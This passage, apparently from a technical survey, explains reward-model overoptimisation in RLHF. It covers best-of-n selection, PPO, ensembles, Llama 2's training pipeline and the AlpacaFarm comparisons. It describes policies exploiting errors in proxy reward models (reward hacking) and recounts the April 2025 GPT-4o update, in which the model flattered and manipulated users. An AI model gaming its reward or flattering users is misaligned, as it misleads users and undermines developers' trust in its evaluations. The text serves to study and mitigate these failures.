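Random error in the proxy explains part of the shortfall. Suppose that a proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and that both follow a bell curve. Choosing responses with high proxy scores then selects partly for high noise. The expected gold gain is the proxy gain multiplied by

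$$\frac{\text{Var(gold)}}{\text{Var(gold)} + \text{Var(noise)}}$$

If the noise has a third of the gold score's variance, the gold score rises by three quarters of any gain in the proxy score. Under this model, the gold score always rises with the proxy score, so this kind of noise can't make the gold score peak and then fall.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to the policy moving away from the data the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. They associate noise with α and this shift away from the training data with β. On that reading, β falls as proxies grow because larger reward models stay accurate further from their training data. A commenter on the forum doubted that the causes separate so cleanly, and the person who replied conceded that the boundaries are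 blurred except in the simple noise case.

Averages also hide irregular changes in the gold score on individual prompts. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 with a 12M proxy returned "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. From *n* = 100 to 1,000 it returned an answer about a tornado, which the proxy scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. At *n* = 30,000 it returned an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55.

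### Limits of the synthetic judge

The gold model thus scored the pothole above the correct answer, the sponge. The experiments measure the gap between a proxy and the gold model, but not the gap between the gold model and human judgement. Every reward model in the study also came from the GPT-3 family. If the proxy and the gold model score the same responses too highly, the gold score won't fall when the policy exploits that shared error. Real overoptimisation could then begin earlier than these curves suggest.

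The PPO settings were mostly defaults, so different settings might give different coefficients or a different curve. Gao and colleagues saw similar-looking results in a second task, answering questions with the help of web pages, but did not fit the formulas there. They also warned against extrapolating to models that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which theirs could not.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with newer models from different families. A 70B reward model based on Llama scored the responses, and Qwen models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters served as proxies. They looked for a scaling law for the amount of data, which Gao and colleagues had not found. The highest gold score that best-of-*n* could reach grew with the square root of the logarithm of *M*, the number of comparisons. For the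 smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for the logarithm of *M* and 80.3% for its square root. The fits using the logarithm and its square root differed clearly only for the larger proxies.

This growth is slow, since increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the square root of log *M* by only 40%. The pattern held, with a slightly worse fit, when the judge's random choices reversed about a third of the labels.

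They derive the law by treating responses as independent draws from a bell curve. If σ is the standard deviation of the true reward and *K* the policy's KL divergence, the gain from *M* comparisons is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where *p* is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons and a *p* of 1%, the logarithm is 8.7, so moving further than 8.7 nats can't raise the limit. Real responses resemble one another, which the model ignores. The limit also assumes that the policy spends its divergence efficiently, so it gives no direct KL target for PPO. Besides best-of-*n*, Aouad and colleagues tested exponential reweighting of samples, but they did not train with PPO.

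### Choosing *n* when the reward model is wrong

Best-of-*n* returns a reward model's rare errors more often as *n* grows. Suppose a reward model is accurate except for one bad response in a thousand, which it scores above everything else. A single sample is bad 0.1% of the time, but best-of-100 returns a bad response 9.5% of the time, and best-of-1,000 does so 63% of the time.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this into a general bound. Let ε be the reward model's typical error (the root of its mean squared error) on the original model's responses, with rewards between 0 and 1. Best-of-*n*'s shortfall against a good comparison policy is then at most a constant times

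$$\frac{C \log(1/\varepsilon)}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

provided *n* is large enough for the original model to have a fair chance of producing good responses. *C* measures how rare the comparison policy's responses are under the original model. For a policy that always gives a response the original model writes 5% of the time, *C* is 20. The first term shrinks as *n* grows, because a good response is more likely to appear. The second term grows because badly overrated responses are more likely to appear too.

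Best-of-*n* can fall short of an ideal method even with the best choice of *n*. If the reward model's error falls to a tenth, the worst-case shortfall of best-of-*n* falls only to about a fifth, while that of an ideal method would fall to a tenth. But when the original model gives every response of the comparison policy a reasonable probability, best-of-*n* with a well-chosen *n* comes close to the ideal.

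Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, replaces the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which penalises large increases in a response's probability more heavily. The best policy under this penalty multiplies each response's probability by a factor that rises linearly with reward, rather than exponentially as under the KL penalty. If the reward model in the toy example wrongly gives C a reward of 10 instead of 3, then at a penalty coefficient of 1 the KL-penalised policy produces C 99.9% of the time and the chi-squared policy produces it 51% of the time.

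Inference-time pessimism samples from this policy without any training. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-*n* with a learned reward model rose at first and then fell as *n* grew. The accuracy of inference-time pessimism did not fall in this way. A developer still has to choose the strength of the penalty, but can then use as many samples as the budget allows. The theory also applies to PPO, whose KL-penalised target policy can fall short of the ideal guarantee at every penalty coefficient.

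### Ensembles of reward models

Another remedy is to train several reward models and distrust responses on which they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares three ways to combine the models' scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

Suppose that three reward models give one response 1.2, 1.0 and 2.6, and another 1.4, 1.5 and 1.3. The first response has the higher mean, 1.6 to 1.4, because one model rates it very highly. The second has the higher minimum, 1.3 to 1.0, and also scores higher when half the variance is subtracted from the mean, 1.40 to 1.35. The mean therefore gives little protection against a single faulty model, while the minimum protects the policy as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the response.

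*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tested ensembles of reward models with PPO, using proxies of 1.3 billion parameters and a gold model of 6.7 billion. Training ran for 15 epochs to provoke overoptimisation. With one ordinary reward model, the gold score rose and then fell, as Gao and colleagues had found. An ensemble of three separate models and a single model with three output layers reached similar gold scores, and the three-output model did better than the ordinary one. The three-output model also avoids the extra memory of a full ensemble, which would raise the number of models in memory from four to six. It needed one epoch of reward-model training, while each member of the full ensemble had three.

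In the forum discussion, the person answering a question about ensembles guessed that ten reward models of 10 million parameters each would do much worse than one of 100 million. An ensemble can't correct an error that all its members share, and models trained on the same comparisons will share many errors. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title states its conclusion that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

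### Retraining the reward model

Collecting new comparisons on the policy's latest responses attacks shared errors more directly, and Anthropic did this weekly. Gao and colleagues used their PPO formula to estimate the benefit. If a policy covers the same total distance *d* in *k* equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the gold score becomes

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

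With the illustrative PPO coefficients and a total *d* of 7.4, where the original peak occurs, the estimate is 1.11 for one stage, 1.88 for two and 2.64 for four. The second stage adds 0.77, and the third and fourth together add about the same. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, and it must fail for very short stages, where the PPO formula is unreliable. Retraining doesn't reduce the part of the shortfall that comes from ordinary noise, since α is unchanged.

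*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports an experimental test with AlpacaFarm's simulated feedback. Overoptimisation decreased over successive rounds and the gains shrank, in line with the formula. But the formula assumes that each round continues from the previous policy, and policies trained this way often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. Restarting from the original model each round was more reliable, though it limited how far the policy could improve.

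### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A change to the reward can get past a developer's checks, as happened when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025).

OpenAI trains such updates by supervised fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of rewards for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. This update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

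For example, suppose that user ratings are added as a new reward. The existing rewards give an honest response 1.0 and a flattering one 0.4, while the ratings give them 0 and 1. If the ratings have a weight of 0.5, the honest response has the higher total, 1.0 to 0.9. At a weight of 0.7, the flattering response has the higher total, 1.1 to 1.0, so training would push the model towards flattery even though the original rewards still favour honesty.

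OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the trial shared a weakness with the reward it was meant to test. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

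By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the model was behaving badly. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. Afterwards it began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a release over behavioural problems even when user trials look good.

OpenAI did not name the reinforcement-learning algorithm it used, so the incident is not evidence about PPO in particular. The company also described its explanation as an early assessment and published no experiment that removed only the user-feedback reward. Selecting the highest-scoring responses could also have increased flattery if the combined reward favoured it.

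## Llama 2 and the choice between selecting samples and PPO

Meta used both selection and PPO to train Llama 2-Chat, which it released in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes five successive versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Meta used only rejection-sampling fine-tuning until RLHF-V4, and after that ran PPO on the model that rejection sampling had produced.

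### From written answers to comparisons

Many of the Llama 2 team initially preferred supervised training on human answers because reinforcement learning had a reputation for instability. They stopped after collecting 27,540 answers. When they checked 180 examples by hand, the fine-tuned model's responses were often as good as the annotators', so they put more effort into collecting comparisons between responses. They later explained that annotators' writing varies in quality and a model trained on it learns the poor answers too, whereas annotators probably vary less when choosing between two responses.

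Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between responses from two variants of the model, and rated how much better their choice was on a four-step scale. The team collected these comparisons in weekly batches, eventually more than 1.4 million in total. Before training each new version of the model, they collected comparisons of responses from the latest existing version, so that the reward models stayed accurate as the responses changed.

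One reward model scored helpfulness and another scored safety. The annotators' ratings entered the loss as a margin *m*, which was larger for clear preferences:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}}) - m\big)$$

If the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31 without a margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1. The margin therefore pushes the reward model to separate the two scores further.

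The helpfulness model matched annotators' preferences on 81% of the pairs they had rated "significantly better", but on only 55% of those they had rated "negligibly better" or unsure. Choosing the best of many samples often requires comparing responses that are this close in quality. Selection was therefore probably better at removing poor responses than at finding the best one.

### Keeping the best of *K* responses

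In each round, the team sampled *K* responses to every prompt from the most recent chat model and scored them with the best available reward model. They used the highest-scoring response to each prompt as the new reference answer for supervised fine-tuning. They then collected comparisons on the new model, trained new reward models and started again. In a comment on Raschka's *LLM Training*, a reader says, citing correspondence with the Llama 2 team, that the team generated and ranked all the samples before fine-tuning began.

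Touvron and colleagues plotted the highest and the median reward among *N* samples, for *N* from 1 to 100, averaged over the training prompts. The median stayed flat, while the maximum kept rising because each extra sample is another chance of a high score. They read the gap between the curves as the potential gain from fine-tuning on the best sample.

The gain from each additional sample shrinks as *N* grows. If the rewards for a prompt were normally distributed, the best of 10 samples would score on average 1.54 standard deviations above the median and the best of 100 would score 2.51 above it, so the last 90 samples would add less than the first 10.

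The gap also overstates the true improvement, since some responses are selected only because the reward model scores them too highly. Fine-tuning may not capture all of the true improvement, because the model has to generalize from the selected responses to prompts it hasn't seen.

The height of the maximum curve depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the responses are. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution over next tokens. If two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10% at a temperature of 1, they have about 85% and 15% at 1.25. A higher temperature produces a wider range of responses to select from, but also more mistakes.

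The best sampling temperature changed as the model was trained, so the team had to keep readjusting it. For a version that had been through RLHF, it was between 1.2 and 1.3 when drawing 10 to 100 samples. The effect of temperature also depended on the prompt. In a test with 25 responses to each of 10 creative and 10 factual prompts, the trained model's responses to creative prompts stayed varied, but it kept giving much the same answer to factual prompts even at higher temperatures. That consistency is desirable for factual questions, but it leaves few distinct answers to select from.

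The team also used the safety reward model to select responses in another way. They added an instruction to be safe and responsible to adversarial prompts, then fine-tuned the language model to give the resulting answers without the instruction. This helped when the model's original answer, given without the instruction, was poor, but could make a good answer vague. They therefore kept the new answer only when the safety reward model scored it above the original.

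### One model's samples for every size

Meta drew samples for selection only from the 70B model and fine-tuned the smaller models on them. Touvron and colleagues call this distillation, which passes a large model's abilities to smaller ones, and leave its effects for later study. This is appealing in practice because one set of samples can be used for every model size, and the 70B model presumably writes better responses than a 7B model could.

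However, the smaller models were no longer learning from their own samples, so they may have lost some of the protection against forgetting that Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal attribute to such training. A small model may also learn to imitate an answer without being able to reproduce the reasoning behind it. The PPO stage partly made up for this, because it trained each model on its own responses.

### Forgetting between rounds

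Through the third version, RLHF-V3, the team trained each model only on samples from the version before it. The models improved overall but lost some abilities. For example, RLHF-V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems.

The team then added the best samples from all previous rounds to the training data. They report that this fixed the problem and brought a considerable improvement, but they published no figures for either claim.

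The Llama 2 paper does not identify the cause of the decline in rhyming. It does note that each new version started again from the base model. A version could therefore learn a chat skill only from its own training examples, which may explain the decline. Suppose rhyme does not affect the reward model's scores, and each version rhymes 80% as often as the examples it learned from. After three rounds, rhyming falls to about half its original rate. Adding samples from the first round restores some of the lost examples.

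PPO limits such losses with its KL penalty, but only on the prompts used in training.

### Breadth and depth

Touvron and colleagues say the two methods differ in breadth and depth. Selection has more breadth because it samples *K* responses to each prompt, while their PPO sampled only one. PPO has more depth because each batch comes from a policy already updated on the previous batch, whereas every sample in a round of selection comes from the policy at the start of the round.

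Meta's PPO runs used fresher samples than selection did. In each iteration, the policy generated 512 responses and trained on them in eight updates before generating more. A run lasted 200 to 400 iterations, so the model generating the samples changed hundreds of times, while under selection it changed once per version. The team noted that repeating selection over several versions made the two methods more alike.

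The distinction applies to these two procedures, not to selection and reinforcement learning in general. The reinforcement learning methods RLOO and GRPO have both breadth and depth because they sample several responses per prompt from the latest policy.

### The PPO stage

PPO needed a single reward, so the team chose between the scores from the helpfulness and safety reward models. They used the safety score for prompts they had tagged as potentially unsafe and for any response that scored below 0.15 on safety, and the helpfulness score for everything else. A response to an ordinary prompt with a helpfulness score of 0.95 and a safety score of 0.10 would receive 0.10. On test data, 89% of the responses below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of unsafe responses.

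The reward scores ran from 0 to 1, which squeezed the scores of good responses together near the top. The Llama 2 team reversed the sigmoid function to spread them out, so that 0.90 became 2.2 and 0.99 became 4.6. They then shifted and rescaled the results to have mean 0 and variance 1, which they found important for stability and for balancing the reward against the KL penalty.

The KL coefficient was 0.01 for the 7B and 13B models and 0.005 for the larger ones. At 0.005, a divergence of 40 nats lowers the reward by only 0.2 standard deviations. The team still considered the penalty useful for stability and for limiting exploitation of the reward model. They also stopped runs early based on results on held-out prompts.

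One iteration with the 70B model took about 330 seconds, so a run of 200 to 400 iterations took roughly 18 to 37 hours. Generation was initially about 20 times slower than necessary because the software had split the model's weights across many machines. The team fixed this by gathering the weights on each machine before generating. A selection pipeline can avoid the problem by generating responses in a separate job.

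### What PPO added

Meta showed the gain from PPO in a graph comparing RLHF-V5 before and after the PPO stage. Raschka reads it as showing that PPO after selection worked better than selection alone, but he would have liked to see a model trained with PPO and no selection.

The graph shows win rates against ChatGPT on 1,586 safety prompts and 584 helpfulness prompts. Meta's reward models judged one set of comparisons and GPT-4 judged the other. Gains judged by the reward models are weak evidence, because PPO had trained the model to raise those reward models' scores. GPT-4, a more neutral judge, gave the final version a smaller lead over ChatGPT, though the win rate was still above 60%.

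Even a clear gain under GPT-4 would not show that PPO is the better method. The PPO version had received more training than the version it was compared with, and Meta reported no run that used the same computation for another round of selection. The chat model had already passed ChatGPT on both safety and helpfulness, as measured by Meta's reward models, after RLHF-V3, before the team used PPO. Much of the progress up to that point probably came from better comparisons and reward models, which would have helped either method.

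The human evaluations compared the finished models with other developers' models, so they don't isolate the effect of PPO either. On helpfulness, the 70B model won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT and tied in 31.5%.

The team also checked for overoptimisation by scoring responses with a separate reward model trained on a range of public preference datasets. Its scores had not diverged from those of the main reward models, and the team suspected that regularly retraining the main models had helped. The main models were also trained partly on public comparisons, so the check could miss errors that they and the separate model had learned from the same examples.

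### Selection methods before and after Llama 2

OpenAI had compared selection with reinforcement learning in *WebGPT* (Nakano and colleagues, 2021), which trained GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web. People preferred best-of-64 answers to single answers from the 175B supervised model 68% of the time, and preferred answers from a PPO-trained model to those same single answers 58% of the time. Combining the two methods added little to best-of-64. Best-of-64 had the advantage of 64 separate attempts at searching, but it had to make them again for every question. *RAFT* (Dong and colleagues, 2023) moved the repeated sampling into training. The policy samples several responses to each prompt in a batch, trains on the best ones and then samples again. On Anthropic's dialogue data, RAFT reached a higher reward than PPO.

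Two methods from Google DeepMind changed other parts of the procedure. *ReST* (2023) generates a large set of samples and fine-tunes on it several times, raising the minimum reward for keeping a response each time. Reusing the samples reduces the amount of generation needed, although Raschka noted that the method lacked a comprehensive comparison with standard PPO. *BOND* (2024) trains the policy to match the distribution of best-of-*n* responses, using a mixture of the forward and reverse KL divergences. It repeatedly imitates best-of-*n* sampling from a slowly updated copy of the policy, so a small *n* can produce a large change over many steps.

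### Whether fresh samples matter

The most direct test of depth keeps everything else the same and changes only where the samples come from. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, did this with a loss that trains on pairs of responses. For a preferred response *y*⁺ and a rejected one *y*⁻, the loss is

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} - m\right)^2$$

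where *m* is a fixed target. With *m* at 0.5, training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other until the ratio between them is 1.65 times what it was under the reference model. Going further increases the loss again.

The offline version trained on a fixed set of stored pairs. The online version sampled both responses from the current policy, and a preference model chose the better one. This preference model was trained on the same stored pairs, so the online version had no extra human judgements. The researchers didn't use PPO because its loss assumes fresh samples, which makes a fair offline version hard to define.

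They ran both versions on OpenAI's summarisation data, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and a set of comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' responses. A separate gold preference model judged the results. On all four datasets, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. The online version generally had a higher win rate at the same KL divergence, and its peak was higher on every dataset, with the largest leads on summarisation and helpfulness.

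Gao and colleagues had warned that KL divergence can be a misleading scale for comparing methods, but the higher peaks don't depend on it. The tuning also favoured the offline version, whose results came from many settings, while the online version used one fixed set. However, the comparison did not equalise computation, and the online version has to train a preference model and generate new responses throughout.

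Tang and colleagues then tested several explanations for the gap. Neither the narrower range of responses in the stored data nor their lower quality convincingly explained it. Larger policies didn't close the gap, and neither did a loss closer to ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Policies trained offline were better at predicting which of two responses people would prefer, but they generated worse responses.

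Data that resembled the starting policy's own responses did help the offline version, and training on such data amounts to imitating the first stage of online training. A round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning can do much the same if the samples come from the model about to be trained on them. This suggests that selection gets part of the benefit of fresh samples, and that the rest depends on how often a developer resamples.

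*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) separates the effect of sampling fresh responses during training from the effect of lowering the probability of bad responses. It compares supervised, reinforcement-learning and pairwise methods on small artificial problems and on full-scale language models. Methods that did either generally performed better than those that did neither. Fresh samples mattered most when the highest-reward responses were unlikely under the starting model, since stored samples then contain few of them.

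According to the paper, both ingredients make training mode-seeking, meaning that it quickly moves probability onto particular good responses instead of spreading it over everything in the data. PPO has both, while rejection-sampling fine-tuning has only the first, and only at the start of each round, so it falls between PPO and supervised training on stored answers.

It is still puzzling that online training helps at all, since the reward model is trained only on the stored comparisons. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy et al., 2025) offers a possible answer. Judging a response is often simpler than writing one, so a reward model may need fewer examples to learn a rule for judging responses than a policy needs to learn to write them. Online training then searches only for policies that do well under that simpler rule, which is a smaller search than fitting a policy directly to the comparisons.

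Their theory predicts that the advantage will disappear when judging is no easier than writing. They tested this by shortening the summaries to two words, and online training then stopped helping. The explanation applies to both selection and PPO, because both use a reward model to judge new responses. It is therefore a reason to train a reward model, but it doesn't show which method should use it.

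### What developers publish now

Meta kept changing its training sequence after Llama 2. Its announcement of Llama 3 in April 2024 listed supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling, PPO and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without scoring new responses during training. The technical report published that July described rounds of rejection sampling, supervised fine-tuning and DPO, with no PPO stage. Meta had tried PPO-style methods and found that DPO needed less computation on large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. For Llama 4, in April 2025, Meta described light supervised fine-tuning, then online reinforcement learning, then DPO, but did not name the reinforcement-learning algorithm.

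DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model R1 (2025) describes selecting samples between two stages of reinforcement learning. In the first stage, DeepSeek trained with GRPO on problems that a verifier could check. It then sampled from that model, kept good responses and fine-tuned the base model on about 800,000 examples, most of them selected reasoning samples. The second stage combined verifiers with learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. In the version later published in *Nature*, DeepSeek says it used the preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training against them could lead the model to exploit them. DeepSeek also fine-tuned smaller models on the 800,000 examples without further reinforcement learning, much as Meta had fine-tuned smaller Llama 2 models on samples from its 70B model.

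Google's *Gemma 3* report (2025) names improved versions of BOND and two related methods, with rewards from human feedback and from checks of code and mathematics. Gemma 3 therefore still uses selection as a target for reinforcement learning. Alibaba's *Qwen3* report (2025) names GRPO for its reasoning stage. A later stage for general abilities includes a reward model trained on human preferences, but the report doesn't specify that stage's algorithm.

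More recent recipes often combine learned and checkable rewards in the same run. In DeepSeek's December 2025 report on V3.2, training still uses GRPO, and a language model scores each response to a general task against criteria written for that prompt. *Step 3.5 Flash* combines verifiers with preference feedback.

Several leading developers disclose less about how they train their models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (2025) says the company trains its reasoning models with reinforcement learning, and Google's report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) mentions both verifiable rewards and rewards from models, but neither names the algorithm. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 (2025) lists human feedback among its training methods but doesn't say how the policy is updated.

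Yang and colleagues write in their 2026 survey that PPO and GRPO dominate current training pipelines. They also find that nearly all methods base each token's credit on the full reward that followed it rather than on a value model's predictions. The survey classifies published research, so it can't show what developers use in undisclosed pipelines.

Selection is harder to count because it rarely appears as an alternative to these methods. Manning's *Rejection Sampling*, a textbook chapter, calls it one of the most widely used methods of preference fine-tuning. Developers apply it after instruction fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from preferences or training with verifiers. A pipeline described as using GRPO may therefore start GRPO from a model trained on selected samples.

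## AlpacaFarm and other head-to-head comparisons on human preferences

Published accounts of training pipelines rarely show how much selection and PPO each contribute. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), Dubois, Li and colleagues ran a controlled comparison in which every method had the same starting model and preference data. They used language models as judges first, then people.

AlpacaFarm fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 10,000 instructions with example answers. This supervised model then wrote pairs of responses to another 10,000 instructions, and judges chose the better response in each pair. Methods that generate new responses could also use 20,000 unlabelled instructions.

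Four of the methods used a reward model trained on the judges' choices. One was PPO with a KL penalty, another was best-of-*n* sampling from the supervised model, and the other two were:

- Expert iteration fine-tuned the supervised model on its own best-of-*n* responses, here for a single round.
- Quark sampled from the current policy at every step, sorted the responses into bins by reward and trained on the top bin, with a KL penalty.

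Three methods had no separate reward model. One was DPO, and the other two were:

- Binary FeedME fine-tuned on the preferred response in each pair.
- Binary reward conditioning trained on both responses, each labelled as preferred or rejected, and then asked the model for a preferred one.

### Simulated judges and human judges

The simulated judges were 13 prompts given to GPT-4, ChatGPT and Davinci003, an earlier OpenAI model. They agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, and another crowdworker did so 66% of the time. When the simulated judges supplied training data, Dubois and colleagues reversed a quarter of their choices at random to imitate human inconsistency.

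This noise affected which method did better. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with people about as often as the 13 judges did, but its choices were much more consistent. Reward models trained on those choices showed no overoptimisation, and best-of-1,024 appeared much better than PPO. With human judges or the noisy simulated ones, win rates rose and then fell as optimisation continued, and PPO came out ahead.

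The table shows how often each system's response beat one from Davinci003 on 805 test instructions. The standard errors are between 1.6 and 1.8 percentage points. Simulated judges supplied both the training comparisons and the final verdicts for the simulated column, and people supplied both for the human column.

| Method | Simulated (%) | Human (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8 | 55.1 |
| DPO | 46.8 | – |
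| Best-of-*n* | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| Expert iteration | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| Supervised, 52,000 examples | 39.2 | 40.7 |
| Supervised, 10,000 examples (starting model) | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| Quark | 35.6 | – |
| Binary reward conditioning | 32.4 | – |

Of the six systems with both figures, only the two supervised models changed places. The rankings agreed less well on ChatGPT, which had a win rate of 61.4% with simulated judges but 52.9% with people, below PPO in the human ranking. The researchers had asked ChatGPT for short answers, and both kinds of judges tended to prefer long ones. In a related test without the length limit, ChatGPT won 89% of its comparisons and the PPO model won 44%.

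Simulated choices that rank methods well don't necessarily train a good model. When people judged the PPO model trained on the noisy simulated choices, it won 43% of comparisons, slightly less than the supervised model it started from.

PPO's lead over best-of-*n* is uncertain. With human judges it was 4.4 points, or about 1.8 standard errors if we treat the two results as independent, and in simulation it was well within the margin of error. PPO's 9.4-point lead over expert iteration with human judges is much more certain. With human feedback, best-of-*n* gained 6.4 points on the starting model, but expert iteration gained only 1.4. Fine-tuning on the best samples therefore produced about a fifth of the gain from selecting them, compared with more than half in simulation.

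Length probably explains some of these differences. With human feedback, responses averaged 278 characters for the starting model, 458 for expert iteration, 565 for best-of-16, and 683 for PPO after 40 steps (624 after 80). The win rates rise in the same order. Length can't be the whole explanation, since Binary FeedME's responses were longer than the starting model's, averaging 371 characters, but did worse.

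### How much tuning each method received

Dubois and colleagues had to change several PPO settings to make training stable. Existing software rescaled the advantages within each minibatch, which caused instability when minibatches were very small, so they rescaled over all 512 responses in a step. They also set λ to 1 and initialized the value model from the reward model.

AlpacaFarm used a KL coefficient of 0.02 for human feedback and 0.002 for simulated feedback. The two reward models' scores had different scales, so a coefficient that worked for one didn't suit the other. The choice of coefficient also depended on when training stopped. PPO ran for 390 steps, or ten passes over the unlabelled instructions, but performance peaked after 40 to 80 steps, so reporting the final checkpoint would have given PPO a worse result.

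AlpacaFarm tested different values of *n* for best-of-*n* and expert iteration. The main table labels best-of-*n* as best-of-1,024, but elsewhere the paper reports a 51% human win rate for best-of-16 and puts the best *n* at about 16. The appendix lists detailed settings for PPO, Quark and DPO, but no learning rate for expert iteration.

Expert iteration chose from 320,000 responses, 16 for each of 20,000 instructions, while PPO had generated only about 20,000 to 41,000 by the time it reached its best checkpoints. But expert iteration drew all its samples from the starting model, whereas PPO sampled from a newly updated policy at every step. Meta's experience with repeated selection suggests that more rounds of expert iteration might have narrowed the gap.

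Quark's result suggests that fresh samples may not have been enough. Quark took as many steps as PPO and sampled as many new responses in each. Its rewards rose during training, but its win rate was no better than the starting model's. One possible reason is that its bins mixed responses to different instructions, so the top bin may have held too many responses to instructions that score highly anyway. *AlpacaFarm* also simplified the method by discarding old responses after each step. The paper is therefore good evidence that tuned PPO can beat one round of selection, but weaker evidence about a well-tuned method that selects repeatedly.

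### Offline selection and reward conditioning

Hu and colleagues at NVIDIA reached a different conclusion about reward conditioning. They used an 8B model and about 100,000 existing responses from the datasets for supervised fine-tuning and reward modelling. They scored each response with a reward model and normalised the scores to a mean of 0. One method kept only responses with scores above 0, another weighted every response by its reward, and a third, conditional alignment, put the score in the prompt during training. At test time, the prompt asked for a score of 5, although most training examples had scores between −2.5 and 2.5.

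The team ranked the models' answers to 160 prompts by hand. Conditional alignment and PPO ranked highest and about equal, followed by filtering, the supervised model and reward weighting, in that order. GPT-4's average scores out of ten were 7.06 for conditional alignment, 7.02 for PPO, 6.45 for the supervised model, 6.05 for filtering and 5.62 for reward weighting.

Both sets of judges therefore preferred PPO to plain filtering, as in *AlpacaFarm*. Conditioning, however, matched PPO here, while in *AlpacaFarm* it did worse than the starting model. The labels in *AlpacaFarm* were less informative. The model was given only two, preferred and rejected, and a quarter of the responses were mislabeled by design. Hu and colleagues used numerical scores, which distinguish an excellent response from one that merely beat a poor alternative, and had about five times as many responses.

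Their human judges considered richness, clarity and friendliness but did not check whether the answers were true. In one example, the models trained with conditional alignment and PPO were asked how many text messages are sent each minute, and both gave a long series of statistics. GPT-4 praised the conditional alignment answer for drawing on a report, without any check that the report existed.

The filtering result also provides little evidence about rejection-sampling fine-tuning, because filtering could only select from responses that people and other models had written, rather than from the policy's own samples.

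### A hybrid of selection and preference training

Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RS-DPO*, did use the model's own samples. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 9,000 conversations, sampled 16 responses to each prompt and scored them with a reward model. Plain selection fine-tuned once on the best response to each prompt. Their hybrid instead formed pairs of responses and kept a pair if

$$\sigma\left(\frac{r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)}{\tau}\right) > \eta$$

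where τ controls how sensitive the test is to the gap between the scores. With τ at 1 and η at 0.85, the better response had to score at least 1.73 points higher. DPO then trained the policy on these pairs.

The table gives win rates against Davinci003 on 300 questions, with GPT-4 as the judge. The supervised model scored 60.2%. The standard errors are between 2.5 and 2.8 percentage points. The hybrid's figures are for η = 0.85.

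| Prompts | Reward model trained on | Plain selection (%) | PPO (%) | Hybrid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpfulness | Many datasets | 60.2 | 69.2 | 74.2 |
| WebGPT questions | Many datasets | 71.0 | 69.8 | 74.9 |
| WebGPT questions | WebGPT only | 68.2 | 65.2 | 72.3 |

PPO clearly beat plain selection on Anthropic's prompts. Selection was ahead on the WebGPT questions, but by margins that could easily be due to chance. The order was the same on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 marks out of ten. PPO scored 5.22 to selection's 4.84 with Anthropic's prompts, and 5.11 to selection's 5.23 with WebGPT's prompts and the same reward model. Khaki and colleagues attribute this partly to the prompts, since WebGPT's are single questions and Anthropic's include longer conversations.

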